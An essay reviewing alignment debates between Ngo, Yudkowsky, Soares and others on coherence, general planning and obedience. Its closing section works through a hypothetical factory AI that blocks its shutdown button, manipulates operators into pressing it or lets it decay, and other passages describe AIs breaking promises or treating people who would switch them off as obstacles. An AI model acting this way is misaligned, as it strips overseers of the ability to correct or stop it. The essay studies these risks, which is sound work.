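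In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that coherence by itself does not make an agent goal-directed, because any behaviour, even a rock's, maximises some utility function. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from the research group AI Impacts, gives the same reason. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that we therefore can't predict anything about what a creature will do just from learning that it maximises expected utility. She gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The traveller might look like the victim of a money pump, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip. Similarly, a creature that twitches all day might be maximising utility because it cares about its exact history of twitches.

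The argument is sound, and the example of the river supports the same conclusion without a contrived score. One could describe the river as valuing low ground with perfect consistency, even though it is not looking for the sea.

Shah's objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's examples because he stipulates what each agent wants. Robert wants to save lives and the pizza eater wants to keep his pennies, and plenty of behaviour is incoherent given those wants. But the wants are then a premise, and Yudkowsky acknowledges in the essay that coherence doesn't settle which things to value, or how much. Anyone who expects a future AI to be coherent about money or paperclips therefore has to show separately that it will care about them.

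Yudkowsky runs into this difficulty in the essay when he considers a player who says she took the sure million because she values the feeling of certainty. He grants that she may simply value that feeling, and that this doesn't fit the formalism, but he objects that a minute of comfort is a poor reason to give up a good chance of another $4 million. That may be wise advice about her priorities, but coherence gives no grounds for it. The same is true of the agent Ngo brought up, who passes up money for honour.

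Grace's title gives her conclusion, that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts points out that this force can act only on a creature whose own choices might thwart its preferences. The stallholder, for example, has a reason to settle on a price if she notices her oranges disappearing, and afterwards she will get more of what she wanted. An AI that already pursues something in the world, but clumsily, could get better at it in the same way. This claim is narrower than the claim that every powerful mind must have goals, and it is compatible with everything Shah argued.

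Yudkowsky also argued that no real mind can compute perfect coherence, but that a machine much cleverer than people will look coherent to them if they cannot spot where it is going in circles. If they know roughly what the machine wants, they may as well predict its behaviour by assuming it is coherent.

### Thornley: agents that leave some options unranked

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He quotes several versions of the claim that any system either acts like an expected utility maximiser or wastes resources, and he denies that the theorems cited in support prove it.

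Arbital's *Coherence theorems* distinguishes two kinds of result. Some show that an agent that can't be viewed as having a consistent ranking must be missing out on something it could have had. Others, called representation theorems, show that if an agent's choices already have certain properties, they fit a certain mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is of the second kind. It doesn't apply to an agent that violates any of its four conditions, so it doesn't establish whether such an agent loses anything.

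Yudkowsky did not rely on that theorem, and a reader's comment on *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* stresses that he never mentions it. He named Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument, but said he didn't know how to demonstrate it simply. Wald's theorem does concern loss. Roughly, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities or performs worse than a rule that matches it. But the theorem starts with a number for how bad each result would be, so it can't show that an agent needs such numbers.

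Thornley's objection is mainly about completeness. Suppose a violinist can't rank a post in Lisbon against one in Oslo, and still can't when Lisbon adds a $500 bonus. She isn't indifferent between the original posts, because if she were, the bonus would make her prefer Lisbon. Her inability to rank them seems to expose her to a loss. With no preference against either trade, she could give up Lisbon with the bonus for Oslo, then Oslo for Lisbon without the bonus, and end up $500 worse off.

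She can protect herself by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down Lisbon with the bonus, so she refuses Lisbon without it and stays in Oslo. Nobody can lead her into that loss, even though she still doesn't rank the two cities.

One reply is that the rule gradually fills in the missing rankings. Once she has made the first swap, she treats Oslo as better than plain Lisbon, though at first she would have accepted either. A stronger reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can miss opportunities. It is like a firm whose two partners can each veto any deal. A coin flip will decide which of two deals the firm is offered. One would earn the first partner $10 and lose the second $1, and the other would do the reverse. If both partners use their vetoes, neither gains anything. If they agree before the flip to accept either deal, each can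 expect to gain $4.50. The firm then acts as if it had a preference where it used to have a gap.

This does push an AI towards complete preferences, but how strongly depends on how often it meets such bargains and whether it can commit itself in advance. Thornley is still right that the theorems don't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences must lose. That matters for safety because an AI with no preference between an early and a late shutdown might have no reason to use resources to prevent either.

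### Ngo asks what the theory has predicted

Even a flawless theorem would not show how closely real minds approach the ideal. When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility. Yudkowsky thought this view of the idea was far too narrow. He considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savannah and they also went to the moon.

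Ngo said he was asking for successful predictions. Yudkowsky replied that there are few, because people usually know the predicted facts already from common sense. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy orgasms. A critic might object that everybody already knew this, he said, but no other theory of the mind specifically predicts it, and organisms could just as easily have wanted to roll down hills. He said expected utility likewise predicts that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities are likelier than others, and prefer actions that are likely to get them what they want a lot. It also predicts that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that prevents them from getting it.

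Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts for something. But people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits data they had already seen, and he thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable safeguard against this. The theory of evolution had later led to surprising predictions, so he expected the same of any theory as deep as Yudkowsky took this one to be. Yudkowsky asked what novel prediction the notion of probability had ever led to. Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, under which the averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that he could then claim every algorithm that uses expected utility, which seemed too easy to him.

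Yudkowsky also pointed out that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans. He said that people who decline to theorise about them out of modesty rely on unstated theories instead. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and sets off, less confident than he would be with a map. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of Yudkowsky's theory were relevant.

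Ngo had the stronger argument in this exchange. People who live by habit and rules of thumb also want some things more than others and dodge regulations, so Yudkowsky's everyday examples don't favour expected utility over its rivals. Apollo is weak evidence about the structure of any one mind, because it took an enormous organisation, with budgets and checklists to keep people's work from conflicting, though it does show how far abilities shaped on the savannah can extend. Expected utility makes at least one sharp prediction about people, that they will choose consistently across Allais's two pairs of gambles, and it is false. Yudkowsky knew this, and his 2017 essay describes the result as an early demonstration that people don't maximise expected utility. Such failures are compatible with an "imperfect shadow" of the ideal, but observations count less against his view as he allows a looser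 fit.

He did make one prediction that could fail. He said that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will by default assign weights to aspects of outcomes and to the paths events might take, and will roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo replied that he still wanted predictions that had already succeeded.

Yudkowsky also suspected a double standard. When Ngo brought up Christiano's essay on how fast AI will take off, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions of the theories in it. He complained that much of the essay explains why its theories shouldn't have to fit even the known pace of hominid evolution. This is a fair complaint about critics, but it doesn't supply the evidence Ngo had asked for.

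### The comparison with recursive self-improvement

Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted a single abstraction too much before. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had emphasised *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI makes itself more intelligent and uses the gain to improve itself again. By 2021, AI had become far more capable without it, largely because developers had put much more computing power into training. Ngo thought that powerful abstractions get messier when applied to the real world, and that the same might happen to consequentialism.

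Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. He compared it to a founder worrying about how to serve a million users when the company will fail much earlier because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The founder's ideas are sound, but the company never reaches the point where they matter. Yudkowsky said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for an already capable AI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human level, and he still believed this. In any case, he saw little connection between self-improvement and consequentialism, and thought consequentialism was a much simpler idea.

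Ngo replied that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes an incorrect one if the person making it assumes, without saying so, that nothing else will matter first. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo then argued that anyone who had known in 2008 that AI held a big surprise should have been less confident that self-improvement was the thing to watch, and that the prospect of another surprise should now lower confidence about consequentialism. Yudkowsky agreed that another surprise was quite possible, but counting on one to help in a particular way seemed to him like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matches. He put the chance of such a "miracle" saving humanity below 10%, largely because people seemed unprepared to make use of one.

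One past misjudgement is weak evidence about a different idea, and Ngo named no mechanism by which consequentialism would not matter. But the assumption he drew out is important even without the comparison. Even if highly coherent planners are as dangerous as Yudkowsky believed, AI systems that fall far short of ideal coherence could do a great deal of useful work and change the world first. We can't determine whether that will happen from the theorems or the moon landings.

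After Yudkowsky explained how much room he left for surprises, Ngo said he was significantly less confident about how much they disagreed, at least about AI cognition. Yudkowsky thought a difference remained, because his model ruled out something that Ngo's allowed.

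## The claim that hard problems require outcome-directed planning

Ngo thought AI might do a great deal of important work before it became the kind of planner Yudkowsky feared. Yudkowsky's replies in the first Ngo and Yudkowsky log add up to an argument that it probably won't. He never numbered the steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Some tasks, including any that would stop other people from building a catastrophic AI, need a long chain of steps that fit together.
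2. The easiest way for training to produce an AI that can find such chains is to produce a general search, which works across many different subproblems.
3. A general search also works for outcomes that nobody trained it to reach.
4. So the first AI systems that can do these tasks will be close to systems that can do catastrophic ones.

Yudkowsky claimed only that hard problems require outcome-directed planning "by default". When Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general and flexible way, Yudkowsky replied that almost nothing is necessary across the whole range of possible designs. His claim was about the first AGI that people become able to build, which he expected to work in one of the easier and simpler ways. Ngo's summary also described him as seeing a deep connection between solving intellectual problems and taking over the world. Yudkowsky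 answered that intellectual problems aren't special, and that by default the same connection holds for chipping flint handaxes if someone happens to learn to do it in a very general way.

The claim is about which kind of ability training will find first, so "require" overstates it. Ngo asked why gradient descent should produce strong general planners more often than other systems that score just as well. Yudkowsky said this depends on how hard one optimises. A difficult problem contains many subproblems, and overlapping patterns that work together are an easy way to solve them all. He expected many ways of searching through possible networks to find such patterns before finding a separate solution for each subproblem.

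In multiplication, a general method can be easier to learn than a list of answers. A table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries. Long multiplication needs only the products of single digits and some rules for carrying, and it also works on four-digit numbers the pupil has never seen. But a pupil who never needs anything beyond 12 × 12 may as well memorise the table. The advantage of the general method grows as the problems become more varied, so how soon an AI learns such a method should depend on what developers train it to do.

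Yudkowsky also cited his old debate with Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. Yudkowsky had pointed out that people design cars without a part of the brain for car design. GPT-3 then turned out to have a simpler structure and generalise more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued for. Ngo agreed that this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson.

### Red cars and blue cars

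Yudkowsky illustrated the third step with cars. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well and isn't a few alterations away from driving blue cars well, because whatever training finds for steering and braking a red car will be very close to what a blue car needs. A developer could try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, whereas leaving blue cars out of the training data won't remove the ability. He later allowed that someone could in principle build a system that drove red cars and was totally unable to drive blue ones, but he did not expect gradient descent to find that system first.

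The comparison is about an AI's abilities rather than its past behavior. An AI might drive only red cars for years and never need to drive a blue one, but it could still drive one if something inside the system directed it to.

Yudkowsky treated Ngo's hypothetical planner in the same way. Ngo had described a system that takes a goal and a situation, real or hypothetical, and prints a plan. Yudkowsky thought such a system would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But an operator could enter the real world as the hypothetical situation, and the planner would become dangerous without any internal change. Soares said some readers would still see a difference between printing a plan and carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, and said a single line of code outside the planner could remove it.

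The car comparison makes the claim clear but gives little reason to believe it. Everyone already knows that paint has nothing to do with driving, but Ngo doubted that designing a molecule and manipulating a person are as alike as driving two cars of different colours. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will predictably overestimate how separable they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities tend to lump those abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who had never heard of separate visual and auditory cortices would be more likely to assume that any mind that sees must also hear.

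### From handaxes to nuclear power

Human evolution is better evidence, because there narrow selection did produce general ability. As Yudkowsky told it, selection favoured people who chipped good handaxes and outwitted their rivals, and the same genes later enabled people to build nuclear power plants, which had played no part in that selection. He suggested that intelligence first rose for a reason such as sexual selection for neatly chipped axes, and that scheming against other people then became an advantage. Scheming required a model of other minds, which people could also apply to themselves, and he thought this self-reflection helped to make their intelligence general. Throughout this time people lived on the same savannah, and selection still favoured whatever traits led to more descendants.

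Yudkowsky added that other animals have failed to find narrow routes to many useful things. Iron claws would help a predator, for example, but no animal smelts iron. He thought an AI might be able to build nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised learning abilities without a general one, but that this would not happen by default. He also warned that animals are an unreliable guide to AI, since computers play chess and no other animal besides humans does. Ngo observed that some things, such as spinning wheels, are trivial for human engineers but very hard for evolution. The lack of iron claws may therefore have more to do with the limits of evolution than with those of specialised minds. People can also fill the gaps in what a less general AI can do, which no one does for a beaver.

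Ngo had two explanations for human generality that need not apply to AI. The first was the *genomic bottleneck*: genes carry very little of what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world again. Ngo thought people would be much worse at novel tasks without this bottleneck. The second was that people evolved while trying to survive, not while solving maths problems. Yudkowsky agreed with both. Ngo concluded that an AI with a different history need not share the human drive for power. At first he said that humans want to take over the world mainly because it resembles taking over a tribe, but he accepted that there were other reasons after Yudkowsky objected.

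The bottleneck came up again on 8 September, when Ngo said that handaxes could lead to nuclear power only because people had to keep learning new goals in every generation. Yudkowsky replied "Huh???", Soares explained what Ngo meant, and Ngo moved on because he felt they had already discussed it. The objection deserved a fuller response because it challenges the second step of the argument. If people became general because each of them had to start from scratch, a network that keeps everything it has learned is under less pressure to become general. But a network trained on a large part of the world's writing is exposed to far more variety than anyone was on the savannah, and variety also favours general methods.

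Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more directly a week later, in their second logged conversation. Ngo argued that people pursue outcomes effectively in modern surroundings only because they can reflect on their own aims, or because the new surroundings strongly resemble the old. Yudkowsky called this false. He said that the brain is large but that what makes its parts work together is simple, and that a simple pattern can carry over even where the resemblance is weak. Humans show that this can happen, but they are one species among millions, so their example can't establish that it usually does.

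### How much agency, and which skills

Ngo was willing to suppose that an AI above some level of intelligence would need deep problem-solving patterns, and that these would lead it to pursue real-world goals. But he thought that level could be well above human intelligence. If so, an AI trained only to answer questions and understand the world might help with alignment before it was inclined to seize power.

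Yudkowsky usually regarded the gap between a village idiot and Einstein as tiny, but he said it might matter here. He thought an AGI at the village idiot's level, trained only on subjects like maths, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo argued that because evolution has done very little to optimise human brains for science, an Einstein-level scientist should be much easier to build than an AI equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought Ngo would overestimate the difference in difficulty as long as he didn't know what the two had in common.

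An AI may also need separate training for some of the skills required to pursue a goal for months. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days. It could be excellent at finding patterns in the data and still forget what it was doing if left running for a month, because nobody had trained its long-term memory. He thought the same about self-awareness, meaning an AI's knowledge that it is an AI and is in training. Almost every organism has some model of itself deeply built in, and he doubted that an AI would develop one without considerable pressure to do so.

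Yudkowsky said he would himself limit how much an AI can attend to at once, though he did not think such tactics added up to safety. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (small pieces of text), could handle about 4,000. After that tenfold extension, he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one, though Ngo would be a little surprised. A hundredfold extension would take an AI from training tasks of eight hours to tasks of about a month, so whether memory extends that far matters a good deal to Ngo's picture.

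These examples reflected Ngo's view that agency comes in degrees. He said that an AI can have a little of the ability to reason about affecting the world, and that how much it has may depend on its training data. Yudkowsky was less interested in the amount than in what an AI needs to have any of this ability at all. By analogy, making a single mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would have been nearly as hard as making many millions. Almost all the difficulty with vaccines lies in making the first dose, but this is less obviously true of memory, which can grow a little at a time.

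They did agree on a rough test for shallow understanding, which was to give the AI an example slightly outside its training data and see whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to say that a future GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 without being able to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He then admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown that the two abilities were awfully close together. So by his own account, systems he regarded as shallow were already generalizing further than he would have guessed.

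### From theorems to strawberries

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of the first session asking how dangerous various kinds of intellectual work would be. Yudkowsky conceded most about theorem proving. He said there would be a plausible way to save the world if aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People could try to build a shallow mind that learned a huge number of proof patterns by setting itself problems, and hope that a broad memory and a deep search would make up for its weak grasp of abstract mathematics. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled it out.

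Ngo imagined a system that understands maths more deeply than people do and perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky replied that human maths is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He said that even an AI mathematician built more like GPT-3 would need an outer program to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. But he thought this program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself.

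Yudkowsky conceded a lot by granting that a theorem prover need not be agentic, because a theorem prover searches hard for a chosen result and so has a goal in the planning sense. The danger of a search therefore depends on its subject as well as its strength, and pure mathematics leaves out the physical world and the people in it.

Ngo regarded alignment research as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky asked him to guess why science would be trickier than proofs. Ngo suggested that people have to understand and judge scientific results, while a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science would have to model it. Ngo thought this was also a matter of degree, because data from a particle collider are very different from the sights and sounds an agent receives through a body it controls.

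Yudkowsky said that an AI working only on observations it had no part in causing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". But he worried that training might still produce an active scientist, if that were a simple way to do the work. He also could not think of a pivotal act that needed only the analysis of someone else's data.

Experiments add a need for planning. A chemist who wonders whether a reaction needs light will put one flask in the sun and another in a cupboard, because the rival hypotheses predict different results for the two. She chooses an action based on what she expects it to lead to, which is the kind of search Yudkowsky had described at the start. Ngo again replied that the difference was one of degree, since a good scientist needs to affect the world much less than a chief executive does.

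They then discussed nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky thought might actually save the world. Ngo asked how designing a nanosystem that assembles itself into a computer differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could already do. Yudkowsky said he might change his mind on this question. If the two tasks were not different in kind, people could perhaps have a later AlphaFold design the nanosystem, and it would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He believed they were different in kind but never spelled out how. He said only that anyone who could explain specifically why no such AI nanoengineer existed yet would see that it needed other kinds of thinking. He also said that one of the more plausible miracles one could describe in advance was a nanoengineer made of shallow patterns that never learned enough to notice the humans around it.

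Ngo proposed judging how likely that was by comparing how much extra reward such an AI gets in training from starting to model people with how much it gets from becoming a better engineer. If modelling people adds little reward, training should push the AI only weakly towards it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody was ever rewarded for building nuclear plants either. But in his own story about human evolution, modelling other people was rewarded directly, because it helped in outwitting them. In that story social cunning turns into engineering skill, whereas Ngo's safe nanoengineer fails only if the reverse happens.

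Ngo also asked whether training could at least get an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would not sort its thoughts into those categories. He said that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. To be safe, it would have to spend so little time on this that it never finished the thought.

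Perhaps the AI could give people only a short description of what to do. Yudkowsky's example was a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is perfectly safe because no work went into it. If a short plan would save the world, he asked, why had people not already thought of it? In his view, either the AI had to understand and steer through many complicated things to find the plan, which would make it dangerous, or the plan would not work. Ngo had no particular plan in mind, so he could not answer the challenge. But Yudkowsky's own example of a bargain with aliens is an exception to his dilemma, because the proof it requires would be very hard to find yet involve no knowledge of people.

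On 14 September Yudkowsky gave a threshold for powerful AI that did not depend on politics or pivotal acts. An AI qualifies if it can build a system that makes two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, and puts them on a plate. He thought the critical ability was to invent a whole engineering discipline in a domain where fully detailed simulations take too much computation to run in large numbers. A program learning Go can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can practise on millions of accurately simulated strawberries. The AI would have to succeed after few trials, so general understanding would be more useful to it and memorised cases less so.

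Ngo called this a pretty reasonable bar. Yudkowsky expected a dangerous planner to meet it first, and the world to end before anyone found a safer way. He did not say that only a dangerous planner could ever meet it.

### How long useful but shallow systems last

Soares suspected that Ngo accepted most of the argument but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much of the danger people would have to face. In his notes of 12 September, he guessed that Ngo would agree that strong plans are dangerous but reply that people should therefore try to save the world without them. He imagined that Ngo could cite AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as signs that this might be possible. Soares expected that systems built from vast numbers of shallow patterns would neither kill people nor save them. He predicted a "phase shift" when AI became able to make much deeper plans, and he put almost none of his effort into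 aligning shallow systems. He admitted that GPT had surprised him and that he might be surprised again.

Two days later he stated the crux more sharply, asking whether to expect a "longish regime of pre-scary cognition" during which people could study AI and learn to align it before dangerous AI arrived. He thought much of Ngo's hope lay in such a period. People might learn practical alignment early on, and partway through they might be able to save the world with the systems they already had.

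Yudkowsky first answered that such a period was possible, and that he would have no right to complain if it came. In a note added in November, he said this had understated his confidence that it would not come. He would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could dramatically increase the world's economic output and people were using it to do so. He thought no single principle ruled this out, but several undramatic things would have to go differently than he expected.

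One of his reasons was that he expected the system that "kills us" to have a setting that makes it more dangerous when someone turns it up. MuZero, another DeepMind game-playing system, can be made to search more deeply, but GPT-3 had no comparable setting. He guessed that fewer than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that could be turned up far enough to be that dangerous.

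Yudkowsky's other reason was that he believed regulation held back the economy more than a lack of technology did. Builders already knew how to make cheap houses, and scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so smarter machines would run into the same rules. Ngo did not think regulation was a strong enough barrier to explain such a sudden change. Earlier, he had asked for the most impressive technology that Yudkowsky expected companies to sell before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky found this very hard to predict, but suggested online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation. Chatbots have since surpassed that level. Ngo had expected something more advanced.

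Yudkowsky's expectations about the economy could therefore come true for reasons unrelated to consequentialism. The relevant evidence is what AI can do while it still fails to transfer its skills to new domains. A long period in which such systems were very useful would support Ngo, even if they could not duplicate a strawberry. But useful systems might also become general gradually, with no visible shift. Several years of useful AI would then give people less time than Ngo hoped, because the systems they were learning to align would themselves be becoming general.

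### Long tasks and "wanting"

Soares returned to the link between hard tasks and goals in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023), which he published under his online name. He was answering people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and who asked when the believers in "agents" would change their minds. In 2025, he and Yudkowsky brought their case to general readers with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

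At that time AI was poor at long tasks, such as a new large-scale engineering project or a series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing. It also showed little behavior that looked like wanting. Soares claimed that the lack of ability and the lack of wanting were more or less the same fact. In his "behaviorist sense", an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

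A long task in the real world keeps producing surprises. An AI that switched to a new target after each one would never finish, so an AI that does finish must keep returning to some target. Soares said this seemed almost tautological to him, and in this form it nearly is. His definition of wanting closely resembles Yudkowsky's test, which a human passes by finding food in every environment, and anything that completes long tasks despite obstacles will meet that definition to some extent.

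Soares then made two claims that are not tautological. The first is that the target an AI keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it on. Soares again gave the example of humans, who did not end up wanting as many descendants as possible. The second is that an AI that has become very good at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as obstacles too.

The definition alone doesn't establish the second claim. Soares counted a chess program as wanting checkmate to a degree because it wins whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board. An assistant might likewise get around every obstacle to the outcome a user has named, then drop that outcome as soon as the user names another. Both count as wanting something in the behaviorist sense. Success at long tasks doesn't show whether either would resist being switched off.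 That depends on whether it can recognise the switch as an obstacle and whether it keeps its target after the request ends.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, reviewed Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* and voted strongly against including it in a collection of the year's best posts. He agreed with its main point. In his version, people who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't work hard on long-term goals of their own, while investors are disappointed by the same fact and are paying to change it. If the investors succeed, that reason for relief will disappear. Byrnes considered this important but not new, and he thought Soares had left out the real reasons for hope.

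Byrnes described three possibilities. First, people could decline to build AI that carries out long tasks on its own and keep a human involved instead, as several commenters had also suggested. Second, developers might be able to design an AI's desires so that betrayal doesn't look attractive in unfamiliar situations. He thought this idea was sound in principle but had doubts about putting it into practice. Third, an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, as many people do, and its desire for integrity could be strong enough to win whenever the two conflict.

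## Goals about outcomes and goals about conduct

On the first day, Ngo suggested that a capable mind could aim roughly at obedience as easily as at paperclips. An AI that aims at paperclips compares plans by how many paperclips would exist afterwards. An obedient AI compares them by whether they follow its operators' instructions, and if the operators tell it to stop halfway, its goal is then to stop. If Ngo was right, an AI could plan very well without having an outcome of its own to protect.

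### Obedience and the book of regulations

In the first Ngo and Yudkowsky log, Ngo made a broader suggestion about deontology. Yudkowsky replied by narrating his immediate thought in the style of a novel: if that were true, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be a lot more efficient.

He reasoned that a simple aim produces complicated behaviour when pursued in a complicated world. A rule book that worked as well without the aim would have to spell out the complications, so it would need a vast number of rules. Suppose a courier has to reach the station by nine through a district with thirty junctions, each of which may be clear, jammed or closed. That makes 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible combinations. The courier's aim fits in one sentence, and with a traffic report she can work out a route. A book that listed a route for every combination would be absurdly long, and an abridged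 one would fail when she met a combination its writers hadn't foreseen.

One reader of the log drew the opposite lesson from bureaucracies. The reader argued that if people were natural consequentialists, officials would treat regulations as helpful guidelines, and offices would run much better than they do. The reader also thought that rule books work surprisingly well, which suggests that people have some innate deontology. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim about how much a list of rules can accomplish.

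Yudkowsky's argument is strong against a mind that consists only of rules, but weaker against obedience. "Do what the operator asks" is as short as "make paperclips", and it also produces complicated behaviour, because operators ask for many different things. But obedience can't replace the search for plans. If the operator asks for a cure for malaria, the AI still has to find a plan that reliably leads to one. Obedience would determine which outcome the AI works towards and when it stops.

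Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, added that rule-following makes agents easier to trust. If one bakery always delivers by seven and a cleverer one delivers whenever it is most profitable, a café owner can rely on the first just by knowing its rule. To rely on the second, she would need to know its costs, its other customers and how far ahead it plans, so the first bakery will win orders that the second loses. Even agents that care only about outcomes can therefore have a reason to bind themselves to rules.

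But that reason lasts only as long as they need the trust. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep a deal it made when it was young, and wouldn't keep it out of honour either. The page says that training it on examples of kept deals might even leave a lasting preference, but that this preference would differ from real deal-keeping in the way that people's desire for ice cream differs from the reproductive success evolution selected them for.

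The same could happen to obedience, but it could also happen to paperclips. On this account, developers who tried to make an AI want paperclips would get an AI that wanted something else. The argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone can choose an AI's aim, but no reason to think that aims about conduct are less likely than aims about outcomes. Ngo's claim about obedience also doesn't depend on his general claim about deontology, which he withdrew.

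### Honour

The subject came up again in the second conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had recommended that people build their understanding of utility by working through a few dozen examples of agents whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility. For each agent, they would work out how to pump money from it or offer it money that it would pass up. Ngo asked about an agent that turns down money because of some high-level concept, such as honour.

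Yudkowsky said that either one can see how this concept of honour helps to reach some later outcome, or pressure towards other final outcomes wouldn't have produced it. A farmer who repays a debt that no court could enforce is an example of the first. He is poorer today, but his neighbours will lend to him again after a bad harvest. An example of the second would be a scruple that never helped anyone achieve anything, since nothing in a process that selects for results would produce it.

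Ngo objected that people often don't see their concepts as means to an end. His example was the instinct not to kill, which evolution had nevertheless produced through optimisation. Yudkowsky replied that this was "a defect of human reflectivity" and not a departure from consequentialist structure, since people can have instincts that serve outcomes without knowing it. He complained that others recognise consequentialism only when someone is thinking in words about what would lead to a given consequence, whereas he could look at something for a few seconds and see how it navigates paths through time.

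Yudkowsky and Ngo took twelve minutes to notice that they had misunderstood each other. Yudkowsky had said that "you" can see honour as helping to reach a destination. He meant that an onlooker can see it this way, but Ngo thought he meant the honourable agent. Yudkowsky said it would not have occurred to him to think anything short of a superintelligence had that much insight into itself. He also doubted that Ngo's example, an instinct not to kill, was even a plausible human universal, because he recalled that fights within the tribe account for 40% of deaths among men of the Yanomami, an Amazonian people.

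Yudkowsky's answer explains where honour might have come from, but not what an honourable person will do when honour is no longer rewarded. Suppose a woman promises a dying friend that she will scatter his ashes at a remote lake, and nobody will ever know whether she went. Selection may have favoured promise-keeping among her ancestors for its outcome, because their neighbours rewarded it, but the preference it produced in her is about her own conduct. She isn't after a reward, so learning that there won't be one doesn't release her from the promise.

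This supports Ngo. If evolution, which selects only by results, could produce minds that care about conduct, then training that rewards results might too. An AI could learn to follow a rule because doing so helped during training, and continue to follow it when it no longer helps.

The two possibilities may also fit any scruple in hindsight, because anyone can call a scruple useful if they can think of a use for it, and a by-product if they can't. Yudkowsky said people would hear him as they hear someone who blames capitalism for every problem, because they had no experience of deep generalisations that really do extend to unobvious cases. That may be true of his critics, but his account of honour would be more convincing if he said in advance which scruples a results-driven process will not produce.

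### Why a good planner would resist correction

Yudkowsky and Soares thought a preference about conduct was most needed, and hardest to get, in the case of shutdown. In Soares's laser comparison, an operator who tries to shut the AI down is one more mirror for the beam to get around. As Soares understood Yudkowsky, people who ask for corrigibility are asking for something very unnatural, a plan that is robust enough to steer history into a narrow band under all kinds of circumstances but gives way whenever certain humans try to point it at a different band.

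Suppose an AI runs a factory and scores the month's result at 100 if it keeps running and 20 if the operators press a shutdown button. There is a 30% chance that they will press it, and blocking the button lowers the score by 5 points. If the AI leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Blocking the button yields 100 − 5 = 95, so the AI blocks it.

Developers could offset the AI's loss by scoring a shutdown at 100 as well. The AI then expects 100 points if it leaves the button alone and 95 if it blocks it, so it leaves it alone. But if the button breaks and the AI would lose 5 points by repairing it, the AI won't do so, because a working button doesn't raise its expected score. If the developers score a shutdown at 120 instead, the AI expects 106 points from leaving matters to chance, but it can get 115 by giving up 5 points to persuade the operators to press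 the button, so it manipulates them.

Adjusting the score for shutdown therefore gives an AI that resists, manipulates, or lets its off switch decay. The developers could instead deduct 1,000 points for any interference with the button, whatever the factory produces. That would be a conduct preference, and it would stop the AI from blocking the button directly. But the AI might still build a second machine to block it, unless the developers' definition of interference covers that too.

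### Byrnes's proposal to combine them

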